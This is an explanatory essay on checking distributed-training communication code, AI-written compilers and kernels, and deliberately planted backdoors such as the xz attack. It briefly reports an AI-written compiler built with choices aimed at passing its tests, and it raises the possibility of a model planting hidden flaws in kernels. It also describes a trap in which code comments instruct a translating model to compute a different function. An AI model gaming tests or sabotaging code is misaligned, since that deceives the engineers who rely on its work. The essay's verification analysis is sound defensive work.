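One chip could collect all the gradients, add them and send the total back, but its network link would be overloaded. The ring algorithm spreads the traffic evenly. Imagine four chips, numbered 0 to 3, each of which sends data only to the next one, with chip 3 sending to chip 0. Every chip cuts its gradient into four pieces and runs the same program:

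```
for step in 0, 1, 2:
    send piece (me - step) mod 4 to the next chip
    wait for piece (me - step - 1) mod 4 from the previous chip
    add it to my own copy

for step in 0, 1, 2:
    send piece (me - step + 1) mod 4 to the next chip
    wait for piece (me - step) mod 4 from the previous chip
    replace my own copy with it
```

In the first loop, partial sums accumulate as they move around the ring. The second loop passes the finished sums to every chip. With four chips, this takes 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 steps. Each chip sends a quarter of the gradient per step, or 1.5 times the gradient's size in total. With N chips, there are 2 × (N − 1) steps and each chip sends 1/N of the gradient per step, so each chip sends less than twice the gradient's size regardless of how many chips are in the ring.

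Suppose every number in chip 0's gradient is 1, and the other three chips hold 10, 100 and 1,000. The correct total is 1,111 everywhere, and a missing or repeated contribution shows up as a wrong digit. After the first loop, the chips hold:

| | Piece 0 | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 0 | 1 | 1,111 | 1,101 | 1,001 |
| Chip 1 | 11 | 10 | 1,111 | 1,011 |
| Chip 2 | 111 | 110 | 100 | 1,111 |
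| Chip 3 | 1,111 | 1,110 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

Each chip has finished one piece, and three more steps give all four finished pieces to everyone.

### A wrong offset, a missing wait and a different order

Suppose a programmer writes the second loop by copying the first and changing only its last line. The `+ 1` is then missing, so each chip starts by sending an unfinished piece, and unfinished numbers overwrite the finished ones. After six steps, all four chips hold 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Piece 0 contains only chip 0's contribution, piece 1 only chip 1's, and so on. The program doesn't crash or hang, and the four chips agree exactly, so a test that only compares them with one another will pass.

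A missing wait causes an error only some of the time. If chip 1 doesn't wait for chip 0 in the first step, it may pass on its own 10 before chip 0's 1 has arrived. The other chips then add correctly to a wrong partial sum, and piece 0 ends up as 1,110 on all four chips. If chip 0's message arrives early enough, the answer is right.

The third kind of mistake is a mismatch in the sequence of collectives that different chips call. Communication libraries generally match calls by their order, so every chip in a group has to make the same calls in the same sequence. If chip 0 starts with one layer's gradient and chip 1 with another's, and the arrays are the same size, the library may add unrelated numbers. If the sizes differ, the chips may wait forever for data that never arrives. The calls can differ between chips when the code branches on the data, for example when one chip's batch contains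 no images and the chip skips the layers that process them.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Amazon's system of that name, which checks training software before a long run. The paper describes a hang in the first run of the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on more than one machine. The run never finished its first step. Every GPU was busy and the logs showed no error, but one exchange of data was still pending on a single GPU.

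The same team found an extra all-reduce call in the code for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The software had already summed one gradient across eight GPUs, and the extra call summed the total again, so the weights received eight times the correct gradient. In the four-chip example, a second all-reduce would turn 1,111 into 4,444.

### Why the loss keeps falling

Engineers usually judge a training run by whether its loss falls. For a small step, the change in the loss is roughly

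−(learning rate) × (g · h)

where g is the true gradient, h is the gradient that the software applied, and the dot stands for multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The loss falls whenever that sum is positive. Suppose g is (3, 4) and a communication fault replaces the second number with zero. The sum is then 9 instead of 25, so the loss still falls, at 36 percent of the proper rate. Nobody would notice without a correct run for comparison.

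Some optimizers make certain faults even harder to detect. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so an error that multiplies a gradient by a constant factor of eight nearly cancels out. The error can still do harm, because many training programs shrink all of a model's gradients when their combined size exceeds a limit, and one inflated gradient can push the total over that limit.

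An error in the scale of the gradients does more harm when its size changes during training. *D3* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports that a multinational company's recommendation models summed the gradients from their GPUs instead of averaging them. The company would train a model on, for example, 128 GPUs and then keep updating it on 64 or 32, which made the sum smaller. Accuracy fell, and the company lost revenue. The fault had gone unnoticed because it had little effect on accuracy until the models had trained for a long time.

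Hugging Face had a similar problem in 2022 while training the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2025) traces the fault to DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library. Each GPU held a full copy of some small layers, but DeepSpeed limited oversized gradients only on the first GPU. The copies, which should have stayed identical, drifted apart while the loss looked normal. The developers found the problem after 10 days, while investigating a different error. In a small reproduction of the fault, merging the copies changed the loss on test data by 2.7 percent after 2,000 iterations and by 4.7 percent after 4,000.

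The training loss can fall even when a bug makes it start far too high. When one framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 expert subnetworks. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 and then declined. The run passed Plumbline's whole-run checks, which test whether training follows its recipe and stays stable but don't test the value of the loss.

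Wen and colleagues found 61 problems in three frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the whole-run checks. Most of the silent problems were outside communication, for instance in preparing the training text or converting saved models. But a falling loss is equally weak evidence that any part of the software is correct, including the communication code.

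### What a small test leaves out

Testing the code on a few chips before the long run will miss some faults. GPUs within one machine usually exchange data over a direct link, while GPUs in different machines use a network, so a single-machine test may never execute the network code. Larger runs also put more pressure on memory and give small errors more chances to build up between chips.

Some failures blamed on scale have other causes, though, and an engineer who knows what to vary can find many large-scale failures on a small system. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of memory during training on eight machines when each GPU in the last group requested hundreds of gigabytes at once. Wen and colleagues reproduced the failure on one machine in about three minutes by training on longer rows of text. Communication between machines played no part in it.

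Timing is harder to control. Suppose a GPU runs two streams, one for calculation and one for communication, with ten operations each. Each stream keeps its own order, but the two can mix freely. Choosing which ten of the 20 positions belong to the first stream fixes the sequence, so the number of interleavings is

20! ÷ (10! × 10!) = 184,756

A third stream of ten operations raises the number of possible sequences to about 5.6 trillion. Most of these give the same result because most operations use different data. But a fault may appear only in one particular sequence, and repeating a test doesn't sample the sequences evenly. On a quiet test machine, the same few are likely to recur.

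If a race condition corrupts one all-reduce in 10 million, a test that makes 100,000 calls (1,000 training steps with 100 all-reduces each) has a 99 percent chance of missing it. A training run of 500,000 steps would make 50 million calls and should hit the race about five times. If 8,192 chips work in 1,024 groups of eight, each making its own calls, the run would produce about 5,000 corrupted sums, or one every 100 steps. The team would have to test one group of eight for 300,000 steps to have a 95 percent chance of catching the race. These figures assume that the race is as likely on the test machine as on a busy cluster, but it is probably less likely.

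Distributed training code is also hard to test because the work can be divided in so many ways. Besides data parallelism, large runs use tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers among chips, and pipeline parallelism, which gives different layers to different chips. A team with 8,192 chips can combine the three in 105 ways, the number of ways to write 8,192 as a product of three ordered factors. Dividing long texts among chips as well, which engineers call context parallelism, raises the number to 560. Choosing a number format and which transfers overlap with calculation adds still more combinations. Some bugs appear only in certain combinations. One in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training library, produced wrong gradients only when tensor and context parallelism were both on.

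Testers also have no full-size reference to compare with, because no single chip can train a large model. Llama 3's largest version has 405 billion weights, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 6.5 TB in total. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. Testers therefore shrink the model or keep only its first few layers to fit on one chip. Even then, the last digits may differ because the ring adds up each piece in a different order than a single chip does.

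Finally, a wrong number may come from the hardware. Jiang and colleagues classified 88 silent training errors and attributed 12 percent to hardware, a category that includes drivers. User code and training frameworks caused 32 percent each. In three of the 20 errors they later reproduced, data went missing on the way from one GPU to another. A faulty driver caused one, and incorrect input/output settings caused the other two. An auditor who saw only the missing data could easily suspect the communication code in all three cases.

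*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) isolates hardware faults by running the same deterministic training on healthy machines and on machines known to give wrong results without warning. Because the training is deterministic, any difference must come from the hardware. A team whose software gives slightly different results on every run can't make this comparison.

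### Communication code written by AI

Language models now write this code too, with mixed success. *CommBench* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested seven models on 101 tasks, from setting up connections to writing complete collectives. The models filled in gaps in existing programs, and the researchers checked that they had changed nothing else. The researchers then ran each program on real multi-GPU systems and used random tests to compare it with an expert's version, which the models never saw.

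GPT-5.5 did best on the first attempt, passing 57.4 percent of the tasks. In 30.7 percent of the tasks, its code both passed and ran at least 95 percent as fast as the expert's. The other models passed between 19.8 and 36.6 percent. Feedback helped considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 66.3 percent when it could revise its code several times, at roughly the cost of one attempt by GPT-5.5.

Many of the failures were obvious because models called nonexistent functions from unfamiliar libraries, and the programs didn't compile. Every model also failed a task that is more relevant to auditing, in which some threads on a single GPU had to fill a block of memory while others waited to read it. In GPT-5.5's version, the waiting threads ran first and the program hung. Gemini's version stopped waiting after a fixed number of tries and read unfilled memory. A test on real hardware caught both bugs because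 they occurred in the ordinary order of execution. The same test would probably miss a bug that occurs once in 10 million calls.

*CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system from the University of Texas at Austin, goes further by searching for faster programs. It rewrites programs so that the GPU starts its own transfers mid-calculation, which avoids the delay of going through the ordinary processor. *CUCo* reports speedups of up to 1.57 times on four workloads, for less than $10 in model fees per workload.

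The system first builds a conservative version in which the chips wait for one another at barriers. A language model comments on errors at this stage. Without it, more than a quarter of the search budget went to programs that failed to compile or got stuck. An evolutionary search then tries less conservative designs. Each candidate must compile and produce correct results in a multi-GPU run before the system measures its speed.

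Varadharajan and colleagues acknowledge that one of the bolder options, replacing barriers with signals between pairs of chips, risks races. The search makes this risk more serious because a candidate that leaves out a necessary wait will often be faster than a correct one. If the data happen to arrive in time during the numerical check, the faulty candidate will pass and rank higher. The search therefore selects for races, much as KernelBench's old timer selected for work hidden on a second stream.

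### Comparing two versions of the same training

Researchers have developed several ways to find such faults without knowing the right answer. D3, the tool that found the recommendation bug, relies on the rule that a model should give nearly the same output whether it trained on one GPU or several, and however the software divided it. The tool generates models and inputs, trains each model under many settings, and compares the outputs for every pair of settings. These settings include the number of processors, how the software splits the model, and the number format.

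Wang and colleagues found 21 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow this way, 12 of them previously unknown. In the recommendation bug, summing and averaging give the same result on one GPU but differ by a factor of two on two GPUs, so an engineer can find the fault by comparing that pair and doesn't need 128 GPUs.

However, the rule can't expose a mistake that every setting shares. Wen and colleagues point out that shared mistakes are likely when a framework first supports a new model, since all its settings use the same new code. To check for them, they compare one training step with the model developer's released implementation, which runs on a CPU in 32-bit precision. The versions they tested had no such implementation for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the check was inconclusive for that model.

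*TTrace* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares intermediate results as well as the final output. It runs one training step on several GPUs and the same step on a single GPU, reassembles the divided arrays, and looks for the first place where the two runs differ. It then reruns the single-GPU version with tiny changes to the input to determine how much difference is normal. In the paper's examples, bugs caused errors about 100 times as large as rounding did.

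A mistake in how Megatron-LM looked up words took 4,000 steps, or six hours and 40 minutes, to produce a 3 percent gap between the loss curves. TTrace found it in one step, which took 54 seconds. It also caught ten other known bugs in NVIDIA's training software and three new ones, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. Six of the 14 involved wrong or missing communication. The whole study used one machine with eight GPUs, which suggests that many faults in distributed code appear even without a large cluster.

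A single step samples only one of the possible timings. TTrace also needs a single-GPU version that the team trusts, and an engineer has to describe correctly how the software divides each array.

### Checking rules while the model trains

TrainCheck, built by Jiang, Zhou and their colleagues, monitors training as it runs. It infers rules from well-made example programs, such as "these copies of the weights are identical on all GPUs," and then checks whether new programs follow them. A difference of 0.00000001 in one number is enough to break that rule. In a reproduction of the BLOOM fault, the software first limited the gradients in the second iteration, and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third.

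TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors, each within one iteration of the fault taking effect. Programs that watched loss, accuracy and gradient size caught two between them. TrainCheck missed one error that made training stop too early and another that corrupted a saved copy of the model. Both faults lay outside the model and optimizer data it follows. Jiang and colleagues also used TrainCheck's rules to find six new bugs in training libraries. In a March 2026 talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang still described the usual monitoring of training as coarse, noisy and only periodic.

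A long run gives TrainCheck many more chances to encounter a rare fault than a test does. But a rule that the copies of the model must agree misses any fault that changes every copy in the same way. With the copied index in the ring algorithm, all four chips hold the same values, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so the copies stay identical. The missing wait leaves 1,110 on every chip, which also satisfies the rule.

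### Proving the plan

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compares a description of the model as if it ran on one device with the execution plan, which lists what each chip calculates and sends during a training step. It replaces the numbers with symbols and uses a solver, a program that searches for values that violate a formula, to show that the two descriptions agree for every input, not just a sample.

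Suppose two chips split a matrix multiplication and calculate partial results r₂ and r₃. Both chips should end up with the true result, r₂ + r₃. If the plan leaves out the all-reduce, one chip has only r₂, and the solver can give an input for which r₂ is the wrong result.

A direct proof for a model with billions of weights would be impossibly large, so TrainVerify proves one stage at a time and combines the proofs. It also replaces the full-size arrays with very small ones. Matrix multiplication repeats the same pattern for every entry, and the paper proves that agreement on the small arrays implies agreement on the full-size ones.

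TrainVerify took eight hours to verify a plan to train Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, and nine hours to verify one for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, on 2,048 GPUs. It ran on one server with 32 processor cores and needed none of those GPUs, so a team could check its plan at full scale before renting the cluster. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from three training frameworks, and TrainVerify caught each one in under a minute.

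This addresses two of the main weaknesses of testing, the lack of a full-size reference and the dependence on chosen inputs. The number of layouts is also less of a problem, because a team only has to prove that the layout it will use is correct, though it needs a new proof whenever it changes the layout. The proof treats the symbols as exact real numbers, so rounding can't cause false alarms, but the proof can't find rounding faults either. The method covers frameworks that produce an explicit plan, such as Microsoft's nnScaler, on which the researchers built their system, but not Megatron-LM, which doesn't produce one.

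### The library beneath the plan

TrainVerify's formulas treat all-reduce as a perfect sum, and the proof doesn't examine the code that carries it out. If a plan calls all-reduce everywhere it should, the proof succeeds, even when the underlying library contains the copied index and returns 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Lu and colleagues say that they leave out kernels, communication libraries and memory buffer management, which other tools would have to check.

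This gap matters more as AI systems write code like CUCo's. In a traditional program, a calculation finishes, a library call moves the data, and the next calculation begins, so a plan can list the three steps separately. CUCo puts the transfer inside the kernel, so the plan lists a single operation. The code inside that operation goes unchecked, as in Yang's graph comparison, so the proof no longer covers the decisions about what waits for what.

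Amazon's Plumbline includes a direct test of the library. It runs each collective on the job's own machines and network settings, using inputs whose correct result comes from a formula, and requires an exact match on every GPU. A test of this kind that put 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on four chips would expose the copied index on the first run. It would expose the missing wait only if chip 0's message happened to be late during the test. Repeating the test with artificial delays on each chip in turn would make it considerably more likely to catch the missing wait. To rule the fault out, someone still has to establish, by reading the code or by proof, that every send comes after the wait it depends on.

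## Can AI-written compilers be checked?

A missing wait in a communication library affects the jobs that use that library, but a compiler fault can affect any program the compiler builds, including the library. Programmers can't find the fault by rereading their own source code, because that code is correct.

The fault often lies in a rule for rewriting code. One version of the compiler framework LLVM wrongly simplified the condition "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3". This simplification is valid only when the first number is smaller than the second, as in "x = 2 or x < 5", which means the same as "x < 5". LLVM compared the two numbers as unsigned, and a 32-bit −3 read as unsigned is 4,294,967,293, so 0 counted as smaller. A program containing such a condition could go wrong whenever x was 0, with no warning to its author.

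*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes this bug, one of hundreds the researchers found. Wrong safety checks of this sort were the most common cause of the bugs.

### Random programs and a vote

Compiler developers have long relied on conformance suites, fixed collections of programs that check whether a compiler follows the language standard. Yang and colleagues' tool, Csmith, instead generates random C programs. Each program does a calculation and prints a checksum, a number that summarizes the final values of its variables. A test harness compiles the program with, say, three compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. If two checksums match and the third differs, the third compiler is probably at fault.

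The vote only works if each program has a single correct result. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behavior undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer. Compilers may do anything with a program that does one of these, so a disagreement wouldn't show that any of them has a bug. Much of Csmith's code exists to avoid these cases.

In three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler the group tested, including those that companies use for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

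Executing a line of a compiler once is weak evidence that the line will work correctly for other programs. GCC's own C tests executed 75.1 percent of its lines. Adding 10,000 random programs raised that only to 75.6 percent, yet random programs exposed bugs that the existing tests had missed.

Random testing also misses bugs. By 2020 Csmith had stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, but Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that other methods still found many. A generator stops finding bugs when the programs it tends to produce don't trigger the ones that remain. In *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, the same three researchers report that their newer tool, YARPGen, found 122 more bugs. Some were in compilers for languages that, like GPU code, apply one program to many numbers at once.

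The 2011 version of Csmith also left out floating-point numbers, which most of the computation in an AI model uses. A vote among GPU compilers on floating-point results would need to count results as matching if they differ by less than a set tolerance.

### The compiler that Csmith couldn't break

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, the part that reads the C source, which the proof did not fully cover at the time. One bug made CompCert treat the comparison −1 ≤ x as false when x could only be 0 or 1.

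Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler could therefore produce an invalid instruction, and the proof didn't prevent this because it relied on the incomplete description. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the code, so this error wasn't silent.

Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimizing passes, where most of GCC's bugs had turned up, after about six years of processor time. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler Yang and colleagues had tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error. The proof seems to have worked for the parts of CompCert it covered, and the faults were outside those parts.

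### A C compiler for $20,000

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000 in model fees. The compiler, which Anthropic announced in February 2026, can build the Linux operating system for three processor families, as well as the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

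Carlini used GCC as the trusted comparison. When Linux failed to run, the agents all got stuck on the same bug, so he wrote a harness that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the system worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness compiled more of the files with GCC until it had narrowed down which ones caused the failure. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with Claude's compiler.

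This was a sensible use of GCC, which people routinely use to build Linux. A company with a new AI chip might have no such compiler to compare with. The method also tests only whether Linux works, so a miscompiled function that never runs during the test would go unnoticed.

Carlini reports that the compiler, even with all optimizations on, produces less efficient code than GCC does with all of them off, and that new features frequently broke old ones. The only human-written paragraph in the description of the *Claude's C Compiler* repository recommends against using the code and warns that "None of it has been validated for correctness."

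*Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) tests the compiler on small handwritten programs. The results matched GCC's on those covering memory layout, function pointers and floating-point special cases, including every printed digit of the sum when 0.001 was added a thousand times. The compiler did much worse on randomly generated programs. In one set of tests, it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

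Regehr (2026), who helped create both tools, then ran YARPGen against the compiler in a loop. He shrank each failing program to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex repair the fault. One bug came from assuming that many unsigned 32-bit numbers would fit in the signed 32-bit range, which ends at about 2.1 billion. Read as a signed number, 3,357,492,005 becomes −937,475,291, so dividing it by three gives a negative answer.

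After 11 fixes, the compiler miscompiled none of about 200,000 YARPGen programs in an overnight run, and none of about 200,000 Csmith programs. For each tool, this result implies with 95 percent confidence that the compiler miscompiles fewer than about one in 67,000 programs of the kind the tool generates. Regehr has no doubt that there are more bugs that these tools can't find.

He describes the 11 as basic mistakes, the sort made by a programmer who hasn't read the C standard closely, and doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC. Most bugs that random testing finds in mature compilers are in the optimizers. Claude's compiler does little optimization, so it had fewer opportunities for bugs than a compiler that has to produce fast GPU code.

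### What two experts found by looking

Lattner (2026), the creator of LLVM, is one of two veterans of the field who also reviewed the compiler. In *The Claude C Compiler*, he says he "spent some time" studying the repository, including its history and design documents. He calls the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" but saw design choices aimed at passing tests, and he concluded that it would not generalize well beyond its test suite.

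The results from random programs support his view of the version Anthropic released. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the design was too specialized to repair, but 11 fixes were enough for the part of C that his tools cover. The fixes Codex made in response to YARPGen's programs also worked on Csmith's, which suggests that it was doing more than patching individual test cases.

Derek Jones has written industrial compilers and a book that goes through the C standard sentence by sentence. He read the compiler's source for a few hours and tested the compiler on examples from the book. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones (2026) reports that at least one optimization, common subexpression elimination, does nothing, although code for it exists. It should compute `a*b` once in an expression such as `a*b + a*b`, but Jones looked at the machine code from a few tests and found that the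 compiler had not done this.

Testing a program's output would never reveal this, because the output is the same either way. Someone who only read the compiler's source could easily conclude that the optimization worked. Jones says that noticing the optimization is missing takes "a very different skill set" from writing it.

Jones also found that the compiler accepts many invalid programs. His longer review, *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, gives examples such as arithmetic on a whole data structure and two conflicting declarations of the same name. The C standard requires compilers to flag such errors, and programmers rely on them to do so. Jones thinks the compiler misses these errors because Claude trained on published code, which mostly compiles. Csmith couldn't have found this weakness because it generates only valid programs.

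Experts caught two things that random testing missed, but they did not establish that the compiler translates valid programs correctly. On February 24 Jones wrote that the generated code worked for his small tests, and by March 2 Regehr had published his 11 bugs. Jones counts 106,000 lines in 351 files. At one minute a line, reading them all would take about 1,770 hours, or 44 working weeks, and a few hours would cover less than 1 percent.

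It is also unclear from the source how the compiler was developed. Jones suspects the prompts contained detailed instructions from somebody who knew compilers well. Carlini says he specified some aspects of the design but gave no details on how to implement them. Jones notes that Anthropic hasn't released the prompts, so outsiders can't check how much expertise a person supplied.

### When the model is the compiler

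Claude's compiler is a fixed program that applies the same rules every time, so 200,000 tests provide some evidence about how it will handle the next program. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) replaces all of Triton's own passes with GPT-6 Astra, which reads a Triton kernel and writes the PTX directly, without fixed rules. NVIDIA's ptxas still produces the binary.

Each kernel has fixed array sizes, launch settings and GPU type. The model proposes a PTX program, and a harness assembles it, runs a sanitizer, compares its output with the Triton version's and times it. Some of the random inputs provoke overflow and loss of precision. Candidates that pass and run faster go into the next round. Across 12 common kernels and three generations of GPU, the resulting programs ran at 0.83 to 2.23 times the speed of tuned Triton. On ten kernels from recent papers, the best reached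 3.34 times.

The model generates a new translation on each run, and any of them could be wrong. Five runs on the same convolution gave speedups between 1.71 and 2.23, so the model had produced different programs. A passing test therefore covers only one PTX program, and a new array size or GPU requires a new translation that has to be checked from scratch.

Engineers could still test the model the way Csmith tests a compiler, by giving it random programs to translate. But Costa and colleagues spent roughly $5 to $12 on each convolution or matrix multiplication. At $5 a translation, 200,000 tests would cost $1 million, and engineers would have to repeat them all for the next version of the model.

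They tried the idea on a small scale. The model translated every kernel in a randomly generated set, each about 150 lines long and with no recognizable purpose. It also handled three traps. In one, a kernel was named ReLU and its comments contained instructions to compute GELU instead, but the model followed the code and not the name. Ordinary compilers discard comments, so conventional test suites have no reason to check for this kind of mistake. Three traps cover only a few of the ways a model could mistake an odd kernel for a familiar one.

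Having a model write each PTX program afresh is in one respect safer than applying a fixed compiler rule. LLVM's bad safety check could damage any program with a matching condition, whereas a slip in one PTX program damages one kernel. That advantage disappears if the model has learned an instruction's behavior incorrectly, because it may then repeat the error in many kernels. Developers fixed LLVM's check in one place, but a model has no single place where they could correct such an error, and a warning in the prompt might not work.

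Because the translator can't be trusted, Costa and colleagues can also require a proof for each translation, a form of translation validation. Their verifier, Volta, runs every thread on symbols instead of numbers, treats floating-point values as exact, and compares the result with that of the Triton version. The table shows the speeds, relative to Triton, of the best kernels with a Volta proof and the best that had passed only numerical tests. All were run on NVIDIA's B200 chip.

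| Kernel | Proved | Tested only |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix–vector multiplication | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Matrix multiplication | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| FlashAttention | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| Convolution | 0.77 | 1.35 |

The proved kernels are slow because the model had to avoid the chip's newest instructions, which the original Volta did not support. The researchers therefore extended Volta, which could then verify the model's unrestricted output for ten of the 12 common kernels and six of the ten recent ones. The four recent kernels it couldn't verify include the three with the largest speedups.

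The extension increased the code that people have to trust from 42,000 lines to 60,000. Costa and colleagues don't claim that the extension is sound, so it might approve an incorrect kernel. CompCert's PowerPC bugs show how that can happen. Each time somebody describes an instruction to a verifier by hand, they might leave out one of its limits.

### Were compilers ever audited by people?

People who are comfortable with unread AI code often reply that nobody reads all of an ordinary compiler either. They are right about that, so the fact that no person has read all of an AI-written compiler is not enough reason to reject it.

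But people have used and repaired GCC and LLVM for years. Application developers independently ran into at least eight of the wrong-code bugs that Csmith had found in them, and each compiler's crash rate fell at least a thousandfold over the versions Yang and colleagues tested. A compiler like Claude's could build a similar record if people used and maintained it. A model that translates each kernel anew can't build one, although a single PTX program that many people share could.

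Ordinary compilers also have developers who understand the individual passes. When Csmith found a bug in LLVM, the team usually fixed it within a week. Claude's compiler now passes Regehr's tests after Codex's repairs, but he can't say whether those repairs are good beyond seeming to work, and he doesn't want to study the code to find out.

Comparing the outputs of different compilers may also become a less reliable check. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, which they attributed to differences in how compilers represent programs internally. Lattner believes that Claude in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. If he is right, agreement between Claude's compiler and either of those two is weaker evidence that the output is correct. Agreement among several compilers written by the same model would be weaker evidence still.

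*AI Won't Eat Compilers*, an essay from December 2025, argues that a model can't replace a compiler because compilers run so often that they must fail less than once in a billion runs. That argument would rule out a model that translated every program on every build unchecked. Costa and colleagues' system generates a kernel once, tests it and can then reuse it, so its reliability depends on how often a faulty kernel passes the tests.

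The essay's objection about debugging is harder to answer. An engineer who suspects that a conventional compiler has miscompiled a program can switch off its passes one at a time until the fault disappears. A model translates Triton to PTX in a single step, so the engineer can still read the PTX but has no intermediate stage to inspect and no rule to correct.

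## Deliberately hidden flaws and the trusting-trust problem

Random programs exposed the bugs in Claude's compiler because nobody had tried to hide them. Someone who plants a flaw can find out which tests a project runs and make sure none of them triggers it. Even thousands of random inputs are unlikely to trigger a flaw that acts only on a single input its author chose.

A deliberate flaw can also look like a mistake, as the deleted barrier in the sum kernel does. An engineer who finds it will probably fix only that line. But if the flaw was deliberate, the engineer should suspect everything else from the same author, which might be a few hundred changes for a human contributor but could be most of a company's kernels for a language model.

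### A half-second delay

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was investigating slow SSH logins on machines running a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution. SSH is the standard program for controlling a computer remotely. A rejected login that normally took 0.299 seconds was taking 0.807. Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was also reporting errors. Freund (2024), who noted that he was not a security researcher, traced both symptoms to xz Utils, a compression package found on most Linux systems, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

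The backdoor would have let its owner run commands on an affected machine without logging in. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how it got into the code. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and kept sending useful ones. Other accounts, which Cox thinks were probably fake, pressed the overworked volunteer who ran the project to share control. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly. Tan released the first backdoored version on February 24, 2024, 34 days before Freund's public warning. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but few systems in ordinary use.

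Some of Tan's changes could pass for accidents. One altered a small program that checks whether a computer supports a security feature called Landlock. A typo kept the check from compiling, so the build always treated the feature as missing. Cox thinks the original maintainer probably approved this change without noticing the typo. When testers reported the Valgrind errors, Tan published a fix unrelated to the real cause. The next day, Tan replaced the files that contained the hidden code and said the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

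The backdoor also stayed inactive under some debugging tools, apparently to hinder investigators. Tan had some control over the testing. In 2023 Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from the project's public random-testing service and switched off one feature during those tests. Cox says switching off the feature may have been innocent.

In *Lessons from XZ Utils*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warns, "Next time, we may not be as lucky." A flaw in a kernel might not cause a noticeable delay. A GPU kernel that runs for 10 microseconds uses roughly 15,000 clock cycles. If a hidden branch takes ten extra cycles to check for one input pattern, it slows the kernel by less than 0.1 percent, which is easily lost in the normal variation between runs.

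### Checks that need less luck

The part of the xz backdoor that activated it existed only in the release archives that Tan prepared and uploaded, so a reviewer who read all the source code in the public repository would not have seen it. The rest was in the repository, in files labeled as test data.

A fairly ordinary rule about which files a build may read would have exposed this backdoor. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes Foreman, a tool that lets a project state which files each stage of a build may read. Compiling a program seldom requires its test files, so the researchers barred the compile stage from reading them. Foreman then warned about exactly the two files that contained the malicious code. The rule doesn't depend on how the backdoor worked, but the researchers chose it after the attack, knowing where the code was hidden.

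Reproducible builds offer a more general check. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it under the same conditions gets the same binary, bit for bit. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, such as the compiler storing the date, a folder name or a user name in its output. Once developers have removed such differences, outsiders can rebuild a published program and compare their binary with the published one. If the publisher or a compromised build server added something during the build, the two will differ.

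A reproducible build would not have exposed the xz backdoor by itself. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out that if the build starts from a compromised archive, everyone reproduces the backdoor. Tan's second patch, in 2021, had even fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes building the program twice, once from the maintainer's archive and once from the repository, and comparing the binaries. Comparing the source files directly works poorly because maintainers often have good reasons to add manuals and generated scripts to an archive. These additions shouldn't change the finished program, so a difference between the binaries deserves investigation. Comparing the binaries would miss a backdoor entirely in the repository, because both builds would contain it.

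Another approach is to look for new behavior. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, describe Lily, a tool that runs a changed program on generated inputs for ten minutes and records which kinds of requests the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version didn't make on the same input.

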